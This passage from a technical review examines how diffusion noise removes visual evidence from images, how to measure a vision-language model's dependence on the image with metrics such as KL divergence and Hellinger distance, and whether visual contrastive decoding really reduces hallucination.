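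The experiment also makes the loss look somewhat greater than it is, because the diffusion model draws one plausible original at random, which may not belong to the most probable class. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the original of a noised picture was a leopard, with the rest spread thinly over hundreds of other classes. On such pictures, a classifier that always named the most probable class would be right half the time, but a randomly drawn original would match the true class only about a quarter of the time.

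As noise is added, an image's class disappears abruptly, while its details fade gradually. Sclocchi and colleagues explain this difference with artificial data built like a tree. A class at the top generates a few large parts, and each part generates smaller ones, down to the visible symbols. Only some combinations of parts are allowed, so neighbouring symbols can correct each other's errors. One version has ten levels, 32 possible symbols, two parts to each feature and eight allowed ways to build it. Their formula for how certainty passes, on average, from one level to the next gives the class a 97% probability when the correct value of each visible symbol has a 35% probability, but only 3%, which is chance, when it has 22%. Small differences near the threshold between these two values grow at every level, so the class is either almost certain or almost completely lost, while the individual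 symbols have no such threshold.

A control experiment supports this explanation. When the data came from two separate clusters with no tree of parts, the class still changed at a characteristic noise level, but every layer of the classifier changed along with it. Small features therefore seem to survive after the class has gone because of the way images are built out of parts.

In a 2024 follow-up, *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues looked at which regions of a picture change together. They made 128 noised and restored versions of each of 344 photographs at every noise level, and compared them patch by patch using CLIP, the type of vision encoder found in LLaVA-1.5. Patches changed in the largest connected blocks at 60–70% of the full process, and the classifier's similarity dropped at about 60%. If the schedule was again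 the linear one, the 60–70% range corresponds to an $\bar\alpha$ falling from about 0.03 to 0.007. The earlier estimate was nearer 50%, perhaps partly because that study plotted the most common similarity at each step, while this one plotted the average.

The follow-up also tested whether the frequency argument alone could produce the effect. In random images with a power-law spectrum but no objects, the regions that changed together kept growing with the noise until the very end. In real photographs, they were largest well before that. The frequency argument thus describes the loss of pixel detail but doesn't predict when an object stops being identifiable. In a VLM test, noise that makes a leopard unidentifiable can still leave evidence that the animal has spots.

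### What an encoder extracts and what a person sees

Pixels can contain information that a particular vision encoder can't extract. Most encoders learned from clean pictures, and noise may put the information in a form they don't handle well.

*Early Estimation of Language to Latent Alignment in Diffusion Models* (Ramos, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compared two encoders on the same noisy inputs. The study generated several images per prompt with the image generator Stable Diffusion XL and tested how early during denoising each encoder could identify the image that would fit the prompt best. Ordinary CLIP could do so by the 40th denoising step, and a version of CLIP fine-tuned on 50,000 half-finished images could do so by the 20th. The images at step 20 therefore already contained useful information that ordinary CLIP didn't detect. These were a generator's intermediate states, which differ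 somewhat from noised photographs, so the step numbers don't carry over to a VLM test.

An encoder's output can remain useful even when noise changes it greatly. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *PixelDiT2*, fed noisy images to DINOv3, an encoder trained on clean ones, and found that its features for each patch moved sharply away from their clean values as the noise grew. They left the encoder unchanged and added a small network that received the noise level and translated the features for an image generator. After 480 rounds of training, the generator's error score (FID, where lower is better) was 1.83 with this help and 2.19 without it. Two attempts to retrain the encoder brought no further improvement. The shifted features evidently still held useful information, at least over part of the noise range.

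Both results complicate premise 1. A VLM's language model receives only the image information that its encoder passes on. If the encoder fails to extract the evidence, that VLM can't use it, even if a better encoder could find it in the pixels. If the encoder passes the evidence on in an altered form, a small network trained on noisy features may be able to read it while the language model, which learned from clean features, can't. Training a classifier on the noised image's visual tokens is therefore a more relevant check than looking at the pixels, but the classifier's success doesn't prove that the language model can use the same information.

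Researchers who track an encoder's output as noise is added also have to choose what to compare it with. In *DiffCAP*, the defence against maliciously altered images mentioned earlier, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure the change in output between successive noising steps and stop adding noise once it is small enough. They derive an upper limit on the expected change, assuming the encoder responds smoothly to its input, and show that the limit shrinks as noise builds up. The change can shrink even as the picture disappears, because an encoder can produce similar outputs for two images that are both almost pure noise. Stability between neighbouring steps is therefore no evidence that the content has survived. A comparison with the clean image's features is more informative, although, as the DINOv3 results show, a large distance from them doesn't establish that the content has gone.

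Human eyesight is a poor substitute for either measurement. *LAION-C* (2025) tested people and vision models on pictures with six kinds of distortion at increasing strength. The best model did about as well as the best person on pictures broken into mosaics, disrupted by glitches or covered with vertical lines. It did far better when stickers or geometric shapes hid part of the picture, or when a checkerboard altered its brightness. But people still outperformed most of the models on the mosaics and glitches, so the gap between human and machine recognition depends on both the distortion and the model. None of the six distortions was plain Gaussian noise, so these results don't show at what $\bar\alpha$ people or models stop recognising a chair.

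Readers also can't reliably judge from a paper's example picture whether the model could still detect an object. A printed example is often smaller than the encoder's input, and shrinking it averages out much of the noise, so a reader may recognise an object that the encoder can't. Human eyes are much more sensitive to low frequencies, which survive longest. But saving the picture for display clips its extreme values, and nobody can add up 10,000 faint pixels by eye as the best detector does.

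## Turning a change in output into a measure of dependence

If the model's answer stays the same after the noise has removed the evidence, that counts against visual dependence only when the measure would have detected a change, which is premise 3. Researchers use several measures, and two of them can give opposite results for the same pair of outputs.

### Measures that look only at the answer

Accuracy drop is the percentage of questions a model gets right with clean images minus the percentage it gets right with noised ones. It needs only the final answers, so it works on commercial models whose probabilities aren't available. But it can greatly understate dependence on the image. Noise may turn one wrong answer into another, which leaves accuracy unchanged, and a correct answer gained by chance on one question cancels a loss on another. The drop also can't exceed the accuracy on clean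 images, which may be low. For the models that Vo and colleagues tested on pictures such as the three-legged bird, the drop could be at most 17 points, even if every answer relied on the picture.

Counting flips, the questions on which the top answer changes, avoids these problems. *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (Favero, Zancato and colleagues, 2024) uses a finer measure. It takes the token that the model ranks first with the image and finds that token's rank without the image. Rank 1 means no flip, and rank 15 means that fourteen other tokens now rank above it. Neither measure changes when the probability of "yes" drops from 0.99 to 0.60, because "yes" still ranks first.

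### Measures that use the probabilities

Write $p(y)$ for the probability of token $y$ with the clean image and $q(y)$ for its probability with the noised one, given the same question and the same preceding words. If the researcher knows which two answers compete, the simplest measure is the log-odds margin between them:

$$m = \log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = \mathrm{logit}(A) - \mathrm{logit}(B)$$

For the black banana, $A$ is "black" and $B$ is "yellow", and dependence is how far the noise lowers $m$. The margin includes only these two answers, so if noise moved probability from both colours to "green" in equal proportion, $m$ would not change.

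KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and has no upper limit. Tokens that were likely with the clean image count most. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Not All Tokens See Equally* why they prefer it to the change in entropy, which measures the model's overall uncertainty. Suppose noise takes a model from 95% "black" and 5% "yellow" to the reverse. The model is as uncertain as before, so the change in entropy is zero, but the KL divergence is 2.65 nats.

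The Hellinger distance also covers the whole vocabulary, but it runs from 0 to 1 and is the same in both directions:

$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_y\left(\sqrt{p(y)}-\sqrt{q(y)}\right)^2}$$

Favero and colleagues define a model's prompt dependency measure as the distance between its outputs with and without the image, and they mostly use Hellinger distance to compute it.

Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-Negative Tokens*, instead look only at the token that appears in the text and take the relative difference in its probability:

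$$d(y) = \frac{p(y)-q(y)}{\max[p(y),\,q(y)]}$$

This lies between −1 and 1, and is positive when noise makes the token less likely.

The table compares these measures for a question with two possible answers, where the first column gives the probability of one of them.

| Clean → noised | Top answer flips? | Fall in log-odds | KL (nats) | Hellinger | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 → 0.15 | yes | 2.14 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
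| 0.002 → 0.0005 | no | 1.39 | 0.0013 | 0.016 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 → 0.60 | no | 4.19 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 0.52 → 0.48 | yes | 0.16 | 0.0032 | 0.028 | 0.08 |

In the first two rows, noise cuts the probability to a quarter, so $d$ is 0.75 in both. But the first row's drop contributes $0.60 \times \log 4 = 0.83$ nats to KL, 300 times as much as the second's $0.002 \times \log 4 = 0.0028$. (The totals in the table are lower because the other answer gains probability, which makes its term negative.) KL is the more sensible measure here of whether the output depended on the image, since a fall from 0.2% to 0.05% hardly affects what the model writes. The last two rows show the weakness of counting flips, which misses a large loss of confidence but registers a trivial change near 50%.

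*Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) compares three measures of dependence by how useful they are in training. Its method scores each token of a model's reasoning by how much it depends on the image, then trains the model only on the top 40%. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 57.5% with KL, 56.9% with Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL), and 50.3% with the plain difference $p(y)-q(y)$ for the token the model had written. The baseline, which did not use dependence scores, reached 55.0%, so selecting tokens by the plain difference reduced accuracy. These results are only indirect evidence of how well each score measures dependence, because a score can pick useful training tokens without measuring dependence accurately.

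KL also has an appealing interpretation, which needs a qualification. Ye and colleagues treat it as the exact amount of information that the image contributes to the next token. Averaged over images, however, the divergence from the output without an image is

$$\mathbb{E}_v\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_v\,\|\,q) = I + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,q)$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between image and token, and $\bar p$ is the average of the model's outputs over all the images that could go with the text so far. The last term is zero only if the model without an image behaves like that average. If the missing image confuses it, KL counts the confusion as information from the image. A noised image can cause the same kind of error, so a large KL still needs premise 2.

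### Estimating KL from one token

A vocabulary can hold more than 100,000 tokens, and computing the full sum at every position takes a lot of memory. Ye and colleagues therefore estimate KL from the one token the model wrote. With $r = q(y)/p(y)$, the estimate is

$$\hat k = (r-1) - \log r$$

which is never negative and, if the model draws its tokens at random from $p$, equals the true KL on average. In the first row of the table, $\hat k$ is 0.64 if the model writes the first answer and 0.37 if it writes the other. Weighted 60 to 40, they average 0.53, the correct value.

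Like $d$, a single $\hat k$ depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. For a token that noise makes less likely, $\hat k = -d-\log(1-d)$, so the fall from 0.002 to 0.0005 also scores 0.64, about 500 times the true KL. This error averages out over many samples because the model generates such a token only once in 500 tries. The estimate is therefore safer for averages over thousands of tokens than for claims about a particular word.

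The estimate also requires randomly drawn tokens to be unbiased. When Ye and colleagues analyzed which words depend on the image, they had the model always write its most probable token. If they used the same estimate there, it was biased. In the first row, it would give 0.64 every time instead of averaging 0.53.

The estimate has become common in training methods, including *PEAR* (2026). Both methods then compress the scores with $\log(1+\hat k)$ so that a few huge values don't dominate. Ye and colleagues also rescale the scores within each response so that the most dependent token scores about 1. This rescaling suits training, but a measurement that used it would give some token a top score even in a response that barely used the image.

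### Sorting the words of a caption

Shen and colleagues used $d$ to study hallucination. They had a fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 MSCOCO photographs in detail, then recomputed the probability of every token with a noised copy of the photograph. They added the noise using a process like that of Leng and colleagues, at step 900 of 1,000. At that step, $\bar\alpha$ would be 0.0003 on the linear schedule and 0.02 on the cosine one. They describe the noised photographs as retaining minimal visual information without blinding the model entirely.

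Tokens with $d$ of at least 0.25 counted as image-positive, those below −0.25 as image-negative, and the rest as image-invariant. Because $d$ is relative, a fall from 0.98 to 0.75 counts as image-invariant, while a fall from 0.002 to 0.001 counts as image-positive.

Most tokens were image-invariant, including most of those that named objects, whether real or hallucinated. About 95% of the hallucinations lay within three tokens of an image-invariant token, while only about half lay within three tokens of an image-positive one. Shen and colleagues conclude that hallucinations among image-invariant tokens come mainly from the language side of the model, not from poor vision.

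The 95% is much weaker evidence than it looks, because there is no base rate to compare it with. A token in the middle of a caption has six neighbours within three places. If 40% of tokens were image-invariant and scattered at random, $1-0.6^6$, or 95%, of all positions would have at least one within three places. Since most tokens were invariant, correctly named objects and commas would probably be near one about as often. The figure for image-positive tokens has the same problem, since about half of all positions would be near one if 11% of tokens were image-positive and scattered at random.

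The training experiments are more informative. Ordinary training on captions weights every token equally. Shen and colleagues gave extra weight either to tokens with positive $d$ or to tokens with negative $d$, in proportion to the size of $d$. The change was mild because no token could count more than about 1.65 times as much as another in the same caption. The table gives the percentage of captions with at least one hallucinated object, the percentage of mentioned objects that were hallucinated, and the percentage of objects in the pictures that the captions mentioned (recall).

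| Model and training data | Equal weights | Stress on image-positive | Stress on image-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 23,000 descriptions | 54.2 / 15.9 / 78.3 | 56.8 / 16.5 / 78.6 | 51.2 / 15.5 / 78.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 150,000 instructions | 57.0 / 16.9 / 78.7 | 52.2 / 14.8 / 79.3 | 48.8 / 13.7 / 77.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, 23,000 descriptions | 54.6 / 15.3 / 77.3 | 52.4 / 15.7 / 77.8 | 51.0 / 15.2 / 76.6 |
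| PaliGemma-3B, 23,000 descriptions | 51.0 / 15.3 / 76.3 | 52.8 / 15.6 / 79.1 | 47.8 / 14.6 / 74.4 |
| Bunny-8B, 71,000 descriptions | 44.4 / 8.7 / 74.4 | 44.0 / 8.5 / 75.9 | 40.4 / 8.5 / 73.5 |

In the middle column, recall rose in all five settings, but both hallucination scores rose in only two. They both fell in two others and moved in opposite directions for LLaVA-1.5-13B. Shen and colleagues nevertheless summarise the column as an increase in both recall and hallucination. Stressing image-negative tokens lowered both hallucination scores in all five settings, though some of the differences are tiny, and lowered recall in four.

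Each result comes from one training run with one random seed. The caption scores are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests that each model was scored on 500 captions. That would give each score a sampling error of about two percentage points, and several of the differences are no larger than that.

An appendix compares noise levels for computing $d$ when stressing image-negative tokens. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, steps 200, 500 and 900 gave nearly the same results, with 50.6–51.2% of captions containing a hallucination. For PaliGemma, increasing the noise from step 200 to step 900 lowered that share from 50.8% to 47.8%, but the captions also mentioned fewer of the objects present, with recall falling from 77.0% to 74.4%.

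They also removed training examples according to the sum of $d$ over their tokens. Dropping the most image-dependent 10% cut the share of captions with a hallucination from 57.0% to 44.4%. Dropping a random 10% also cut it, to 52.8%, so part of the improvement was unrelated to dependence. Dropping the top 20% gave 48.4%, which is worse than dropping the top 10% and another sign that single runs vary considerably.

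### Dependence is not correctness

$d$ measures whether a word came from the picture, not whether the model read the picture correctly. If a model mistakes a coat on a chair for a dog, noise that hides the coat will lower the probability of "dog", so the word is image-positive even though it is wrong. Similarly, "yellow" can be image-invariant even when it correctly describes a yellow banana. This is why training on image-dependent words could increase hallucination, and why removing the most image-dependent examples could reduce it.

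Ye and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-3B describe 5,000 MSCOCO photographs and found higher average dependence for objects that were in the photographs than for hallucinated ones. This is consistent with the idea that many hallucinations come from the language prior, but because the difference is only in averages, many others could still come from misreading the image.

Such misreadings are common in mathematical problems with diagrams. *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (2026) examined the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 questions. Of the tokens the paper identified as turning points in failed reasoning, 68.5% were errors in reading the image and 18.8% were errors in reasoning from evidence the model had read correctly. A noise test doesn't distinguish a correct reading of a diagram from a mistaken one, so a study of both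 dependence on the image and correctness has to score correctness separately.

### Earlier words carry the image

All the token-level measures above keep the preceding words fixed. The model wrote those words with the clean image available, so they contain some information from it. Suppose the model writes "The banana is black, so the answer is black." With a noised image, the probability of the first "black" might fall from 0.90 to 0.10, while that of the second might only fall from 0.99 to 0.98, because the answer is already in the text. The second "black" looks independent of the image by any of these measures, even though the model would not have written it without the image.

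Dependence on the image can vary within a single name. In a caption that mentions a "Nintendo Wii console", Shen and colleagues found that the first token, "N", and the last, "console", depended on the image, while the tokens between them did not. Favero and colleagues give the example of "Peanut bu", which even a model without the image can complete. In another caption, after text that mentioned a man who was probably a chef, "kitchen" was already very likely without the image.

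The fixed prefix is not a mistake in the mathematics. If $P$ and $Q$ are the model's distributions over whole responses with the clean and the noised image, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\Big]$$

The left side is the dependence of the whole response on the image. The right side adds up the dependence of each token, measured given the preceding words, which the model wrote from the clean image. The total is therefore correct, but fixing the preceding words distorts how it is divided among the words. The first word to reveal a fact gets all the credit, and later words that rely on the same fact get almost none.

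Cho, Park and Park (2026), in *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?*, provide direct evidence that text can stand in for a picture. They had a model answer short questions about geometry diagrams, such as what length appears on a line. They then removed the diagrams and gave the model either those answers or altered ones that contradicted them, while keeping its reasoning fixed. Measured by mean KL divergence, altering the answers affected the tokens that had depended most on the diagram over 17 times as much as the other tokens. The answers came from separate questions rather than the model's own earlier reasoning, but the result shows how much visual information a few words can convey.

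The same effect complicates the finding that models rely less on the image as they write. Favero and colleagues found that the prompt dependency measure fell over the course of LLaVA's captions. After about 30 tokens, the top token with the image was, on average, close to being the top token without it. The number of hallucinated objects rose as the measure fell. They suggest that the model gradually loses the visual information, but they also note that a low score is harmless if the text already contains everything relevant. The measure would fall under either explanation, so the fall alone can't distinguish between them.

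*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) deleted the visual tokens partway through a response and let the model continue. Early deletion lowered accuracy, especially on mathematical and logical problems. Deletion after about 200 generated tokens made little difference, and on two of the benchmarks 100 tokens were enough. A model that keeps its accuracy when the image is deleted at token 300 has probably already written down what it needed from the image, so the result doesn't show that it could have done without the image.

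The score doesn't always fall as text accumulates, though. *Thinking Diffusion* (Kim, Kang and Choi, 2026) applied the Hellinger measure to LaViDa, a model that fills in a whole response over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. LaViDa's dependence on the image started low and rose, while LLaVA-1.5's started high and fell. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that LaViDa often settles on an answer before it has made much use of the image. The order in which LaViDa fills in tokens may also contribute, since it keeps the ones it is most confident about first, and these may include many stock phrases that don't depend on the image.

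To test whether a final answer depended on the image, a researcher should have the model regenerate the whole response from the noised image and compare the final answers. The two responses will soon differ, so they can't be compared token by token, and the researcher has to sample several responses to each image to estimate how often each answer occurs. A fixed prefix is still useful for finding where visual information first enters a response.

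### Most of the dependence lies in a few tokens

Cho and colleagues also measured how unevenly dependence is spread across tokens. They compared predictions with and without the image at 1,050,423 tokens of reasoning about geometry problems and picked out roughly the top 3% in each response. These 33,180 tokens, 3.2% of the total, accounted for 74.1% of the total dependence score. Their average score was about 88 times that of the other tokens.

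Some of this unevenness comes from the method. The preceding words stayed fixed, so a length that the model read off the diagram affects the scores mainly at its first mention. The scores were also noisy estimates of KL, so selecting the highest of many favours overestimates. Removing the image may give a different distribution from adding noise.

It is common for most tokens to depend little on the image. Huang and colleagues found that the number of tokens fell roughly exponentially as dependence rose. Numbers, geometric terms and logical operators were prominent among the most dependent tokens. A model doesn't need the image to produce words like "the" and "therefore", so we would expect most tokens to be image-invariant even if the model uses images well. Their invariance is therefore weak support for the suggestion by Shen and colleagues that training puts too little emphasis on extracting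 information from images.

An average over a whole response can hide the dependence that matters. If noise changes only one number in a 400-token solution, the average barely changes, even though the final answer may be different. Researchers can avoid this by choosing in advance the tokens that state the relevant fact, such as the colour or the number of legs, and reporting the change in those tokens separately. The same measures work when the noise covers only part of the picture.

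### Why one noised image is not enough

Gaussian noise is random, so two noised copies of a photograph at the same $\bar\alpha$ can lead to different outputs. Suppose the probability of "black" is 0.90 with the clean banana, 0.05 with one noised copy and 0.65 with another. Then $d$ is 0.94 for the first copy and 0.28 for the second. A study that used only one of these copies would report either almost complete dependence or a value just above the cutoff for image-positive tokens. Averaging $d$ over 16 independent draws reduces the random error to a quarter of that from a single draw.

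The KL result depends on whether the researcher averages the divergences or the probabilities. With "not black" treated as a single alternative, the two copies have divergences of 2.38 and 0.17 nats, which average 1.27. If the researcher averages the probabilities first, "black" has a probability of 0.35 and the KL is 0.66 nats. Averaging the divergences never gives a smaller result than averaging the probabilities first. It measures how far a typical noised copy moves the output, whereas averaging the probabilities first measures how far the noise moves the output on average and lets random shifts in opposite directions cancel.

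Such shifts can occur even when the picture has lost nothing. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, compared two changes in the predictions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on mathematical problems. One, $S$, was the KL divergence after severe damage to the image, such as random black patches. The other, $S'$, was the KL divergence after Gaussian noise too faint to affect what the image showed. Many of the tokens with a high $S$ also had a high $S'$, so their predictions moved a lot in response to meaningless changes in pixel values. They discount such tokens with the score

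$$\mathrm{RVD} = S\cdot\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{S'}{S+\eta}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is a small constant. When $\eta$ is negligible, this is simply $S-S'$, or zero if $S'$ is larger.

A noise test can include a very low noise level as a control. Averaging KL over more draws makes the result more precise but doesn't bring it to zero, because KL is never negative, so random shifts add to it instead of cancelling out. If faint noise produces a KL of 0.2 nats and heavy noise produces 0.25, most of the apparent dependence on the image may be sensitivity to noise of any strength.

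## Contrasting answers to clean and noised images

The fall in an answer's log-odds between a clean and a noised image measures how much the answer depended on the image. Leng and colleagues brought diffusion noise into VLM research in November 2023 by using the same comparison to change the answer. Their method, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), runs the model on both versions of the image and favours words that noise makes less likely. VCD raised benchmark scores, but later experiments traced most of the gains to other causes, although the gains had at first seemed to confirm that a noised image reveals the model's language prior.

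### How the contrast works

Contrastive decoding in general, as the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) defines it, picks the next token by a weighted difference between two sets of logits. In VCD, one set comes from the clean image $v$ and the other from the noised image $v'$:

$$\mathrm{logit}_{\mathrm{VCD}}(y) = (1+\alpha)\,\mathrm{logit}(y \mid v) - \alpha\,\mathrm{logit}(y \mid v')$$

The strength $\alpha$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ of the noise schedule) is usually 1, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary decoding. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities with the clean and the noised image, the formula is equivalent to

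$$p_{\mathrm{VCD}}(y) \propto p(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose a model looking at the black banana gives "yellow" a probability of 0.55 and "black" 0.45, and that adding noise to the image changes these to 0.90 and 0.10. With $\alpha = 1$, "black" scores $0.45 \times 0.45/0.10 = 2.03$ and "yellow" scores $0.55 \times 0.55/0.90 = 0.34$. Dividing each score by their sum gives "black" a probability of 0.86, so VCD corrects the answer.

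The same multiplication can promote nonsense. If noise cut the probability of some irrelevant word from 0.001 to 0.000001, that word would score 1.0, three times as much as "yellow". VCD therefore discards every word that the clean image makes much less likely than the top word, and keeps only those with

$$p(y) \ge \beta \max_w p(w)$$

Leng and colleagues call this the adaptive plausibility constraint and normally set $\beta$ to 0.1. In the example, the cutoff is 0.055, which removes the irrelevant word and keeps both colours.

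For two competing answers, let $m$ be the log-odds margin with the clean image and $m'$ the margin with the noised one. Then

$$m_{\mathrm{VCD}} = m + \alpha\,(m - m')$$

VCD adds the measured fall in log-odds to the original margin. This favors the correct answer only if noise lowers its odds relative to the wrong one.

Leng and colleagues expect that to happen because they assume the model's answers to the noised image reflect its language prior and habits learned in training. Their evidence is the black banana and the hallucinations of common and co-occurring objects under noise. This shows that priors influence some answers to noised images, but not that hallucinations about clean images have the same source, or that answers to noised images reflect only the prior.

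When asked whether a picture contains a chair, a model may simply answer "no" if noise keeps it from making one out. If its probability of "yes" is 0.40 with the clean image and 0.10 with the noised one, VCD raises the probability to 0.80, whether or not the picture contains a chair.

### The gains reported in 2023

Leng and colleagues compared VCD mainly with sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability. They also tried greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5 on the POPE questions whose absent objects are chosen at random. The last column is calculated from their precision and recall for 3,000 questions, half of them about absent objects.

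| Decoding | Accuracy | Present objects found | False "yes" answers out of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.29% | 72.80% | about 93 |
| Sampling with VCD | 87.73% | 83.28% | about 117 |
| Greedy | 87.10% | 76.29% | about 31 |
| Greedy with VCD | 88.49% | 84.56% | about 114 |

VCD raised accuracy by 4.4 points with sampling but only 1.4 with greedy decoding. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding, without a second image, raised it by 3.8 points. Under greedy decoding, VCD more than tripled the number of absent objects that the model reported as present, although it was meant to reduce hallucination. Accuracy still rose because the model also correctly reported more of the objects that were present.

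The results differed for another model, InstructBLIP. With sampling, its accuracy on the same questions rose from 80.71% to 84.53%, and its false "yes" answers fell from about 267 to about 154. A general shift towards "yes" can't explain these changes.

Leng and colleagues also varied the noise and scored LLaVA-1.5 on the four MME subtasks they used to measure hallucination, where the maximum total score is 800.

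| Noise steps | MME hallucination score with VCD | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 586.67 | 11.67 |
| 500 | 591.67 | 36.06 |
| 700 | 578.89 | 19.17 |
| 999 | 557.78 | 1.92 |

Without VCD, the score was 565.33 (standard deviation 32.92). The scores for the first three noise settings are hard to tell apart, and the score for the last is no better than with ordinary sampling. These step numbers also don't show how much noise the images had, because the printed schedule doesn't fit the results.

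At 500 steps, raising the cutoff $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the score from 591.67 to 635.00, a bigger difference than between any two noise settings. With no cutoff, the score was 577.22, only 12 points above ordinary sampling. Increasing $\alpha$, the strength of the subtraction, from 0.25 to 1 changed the score by less than 14 points. If subtracting the noised logits had been the main source of the gain, we would expect this fourfold increase to matter more.

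### A shift towards "yes" and less random sampling

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, attributed VCD's success on POPE to two effects unrelated to hallucination. The first is a change in how often the model answers "yes". Under greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to 39.2% of the random-object questions on MSCOCO pictures, although "yes" was correct for 50%. With the noised images alone, it answered "yes" to 28.2%. VCD subtracts the logits produced with the noised images, which raised the share of "yes" answers to 46.4%.

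If that shift explains the gain, a cruder way of producing more "yes" answers should work too. Yin and colleagues tried two methods that didn't use a noised image. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the question, and the other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities were close. The table gives accuracy on MSCOCO pictures, with the percentage of "yes" answers in brackets.

| Greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Random objects | Common objects | Objects that usually co-occur |
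|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.1 (39.2) | 85.8 (40.4) | 83.6 (42.6) |
| VCD | 88.6 (46.4) | 86.2 (48.8) | 81.9 (53.1) |
| Prompt asking for "yes" | 87.6 (40.2) | 86.2 (41.6) | 83.7 (44.0) |
| Close calls changed to "yes" | 89.6 (44.2) | 87.3 (46.5) | 83.6 (50.1) |

Changing close calls to "yes" matched or beat VCD in every column. VCD lost accuracy on objects that usually co-occur with those in the picture, where a correction for co-occurrence habits should help most.

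On pictures from two other collections, A-OKVQA and GQA, VCD lowered accuracy in all twelve comparisons, by between 0.7 and 3.3 points. The excess of "yes" answers that Yin and colleagues blame for such losses can't fully explain them. On the random-object questions for GQA, VCD moved LLaVA-1.5-13B from 45.1% "yes" answers to a nearly even 49.7%, but accuracy still fell from 89.5% to 88.1%. The contrast evidently also turned some right answers into wrong ones.

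The second effect comes from the cutoff. In one of the paper's examples, the model is asked about a cell phone that isn't there and gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling without the cutoff produces the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, "yes" falls just below the cutoff of 9.12%, so the model always answers "no". The cutoff makes sampling behave like greedy decoding whenever the model is more than about 91% sure of a yes-or-no answer.

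To isolate this effect, Yin and colleagues applied the cutoff to ordinary sampling without contrast. On common-object questions about GQA pictures, this raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 77.3% to 78.6%, close to VCD's 78.7%. They conclude that the cutoff accounts for nearly all of VCD's gain under sampling. That holds for this subset, but on random-object questions about MSCOCO pictures, the cutoff accounted for only 1.8 of the 4.2 percentage points VCD gained. The shift towards "yes" plausibly explains the rest, since the model answered "yes" too rarely on those questions.

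VCD did even worse on tests where a shift towards "yes" doesn't help. Under greedy decoding, it lowered the MME perception score from 1475.1 to 1389.9 and raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 21.6% to 25.4%. In the original cutoff experiment, Leng and colleagues' VCD with $\beta = 0.5$ scored 1474.0 on MME perception, almost the same as the 1475.1 that Yin and colleagues report for greedy decoding without VCD, although Yin and colleagues don't name the model they used for that figure.

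### Whether the contrast recognises a hallucination

Even if the balance of answers explains the scores, VCD could push harder against hallucinations than against correct answers. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this on 9,000 POPE questions with LLaVA-1.5-7B. They measured how far VCD moved the log-odds of "yes" for the 3,453 correct and 257 hallucinated "yes" answers that the model gave from the clean image.

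VCD strengthened the "yes" in both groups, by an average of 3.60 for correct answers and 3.32 for hallucinations. It strengthened 96.5% of the hallucinations. When the answers are ranked by how much VCD strengthened them, a random hallucination is about equally likely to rank above or below a random correct answer (52.3%, with a confidence interval that includes 50%). The test could have detected a selective effect 1/24 the size of VCD's average increase.

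Bendre and colleagues then replaced VCD with a single constant added to the log-odds of "yes" on every question. Greedy decoding scored 85.49% and VCD 85.04%. A constant equal to VCD's average shift scored 86.48%, and the best constant scored 86.86%. The variation in VCD's shift from question to question, the only part of VCD that reflects the image, therefore made the answers worse.

The effect does not appear to be the uniform shift they describe. Their average push over all 9,000 questions was 1.23, which implies about −0.4 on the questions the model had answered "no". Noise therefore weakened "yes" answers a great deal and "no" answers slightly. Some of that difference is expected, because strong "yes" answers had more room to weaken. The pattern fits a loss of visual evidence better than a fixed preference for "no".

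Captions gave a similar result. LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated an object in 57.4% of captions with plain sampling, 57.2% with VCD, 53.4% with the cutoff alone and 50.0% with greedy decoding. Replacing VCD's adjustments with random numbers of roughly the same mean and spread gave 51.4%. With 500 pictures, small differences mean little, but none of these results suggests that the contrast itself helped.

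Bendre and colleagues also report that VCD boosted 66.5% of the hallucinated object words in the captions and 61.1% of the correct ones. Both figures are inflated because boosting a word makes it more likely to appear. Among the ten leading candidates at each position, whether or not they appeared, VCD boosted 49.7% of hallucinated objects and 53.3% of real ones, a small difference in the intended direction.

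*CONCOR* offers a partial defence of contrastive decoding in general. Its main test shows a model 2,000 MSCOCO pictures, asks which of five objects is visible, and measures whether the contrast increases the correct object's lead over the other four. It repeats each question with the options in five orders, to cancel any preference for a particular letter, and reads the logits before applying any cutoff. Neither a bias towards "yes" nor the cutoff can therefore produce a gain.

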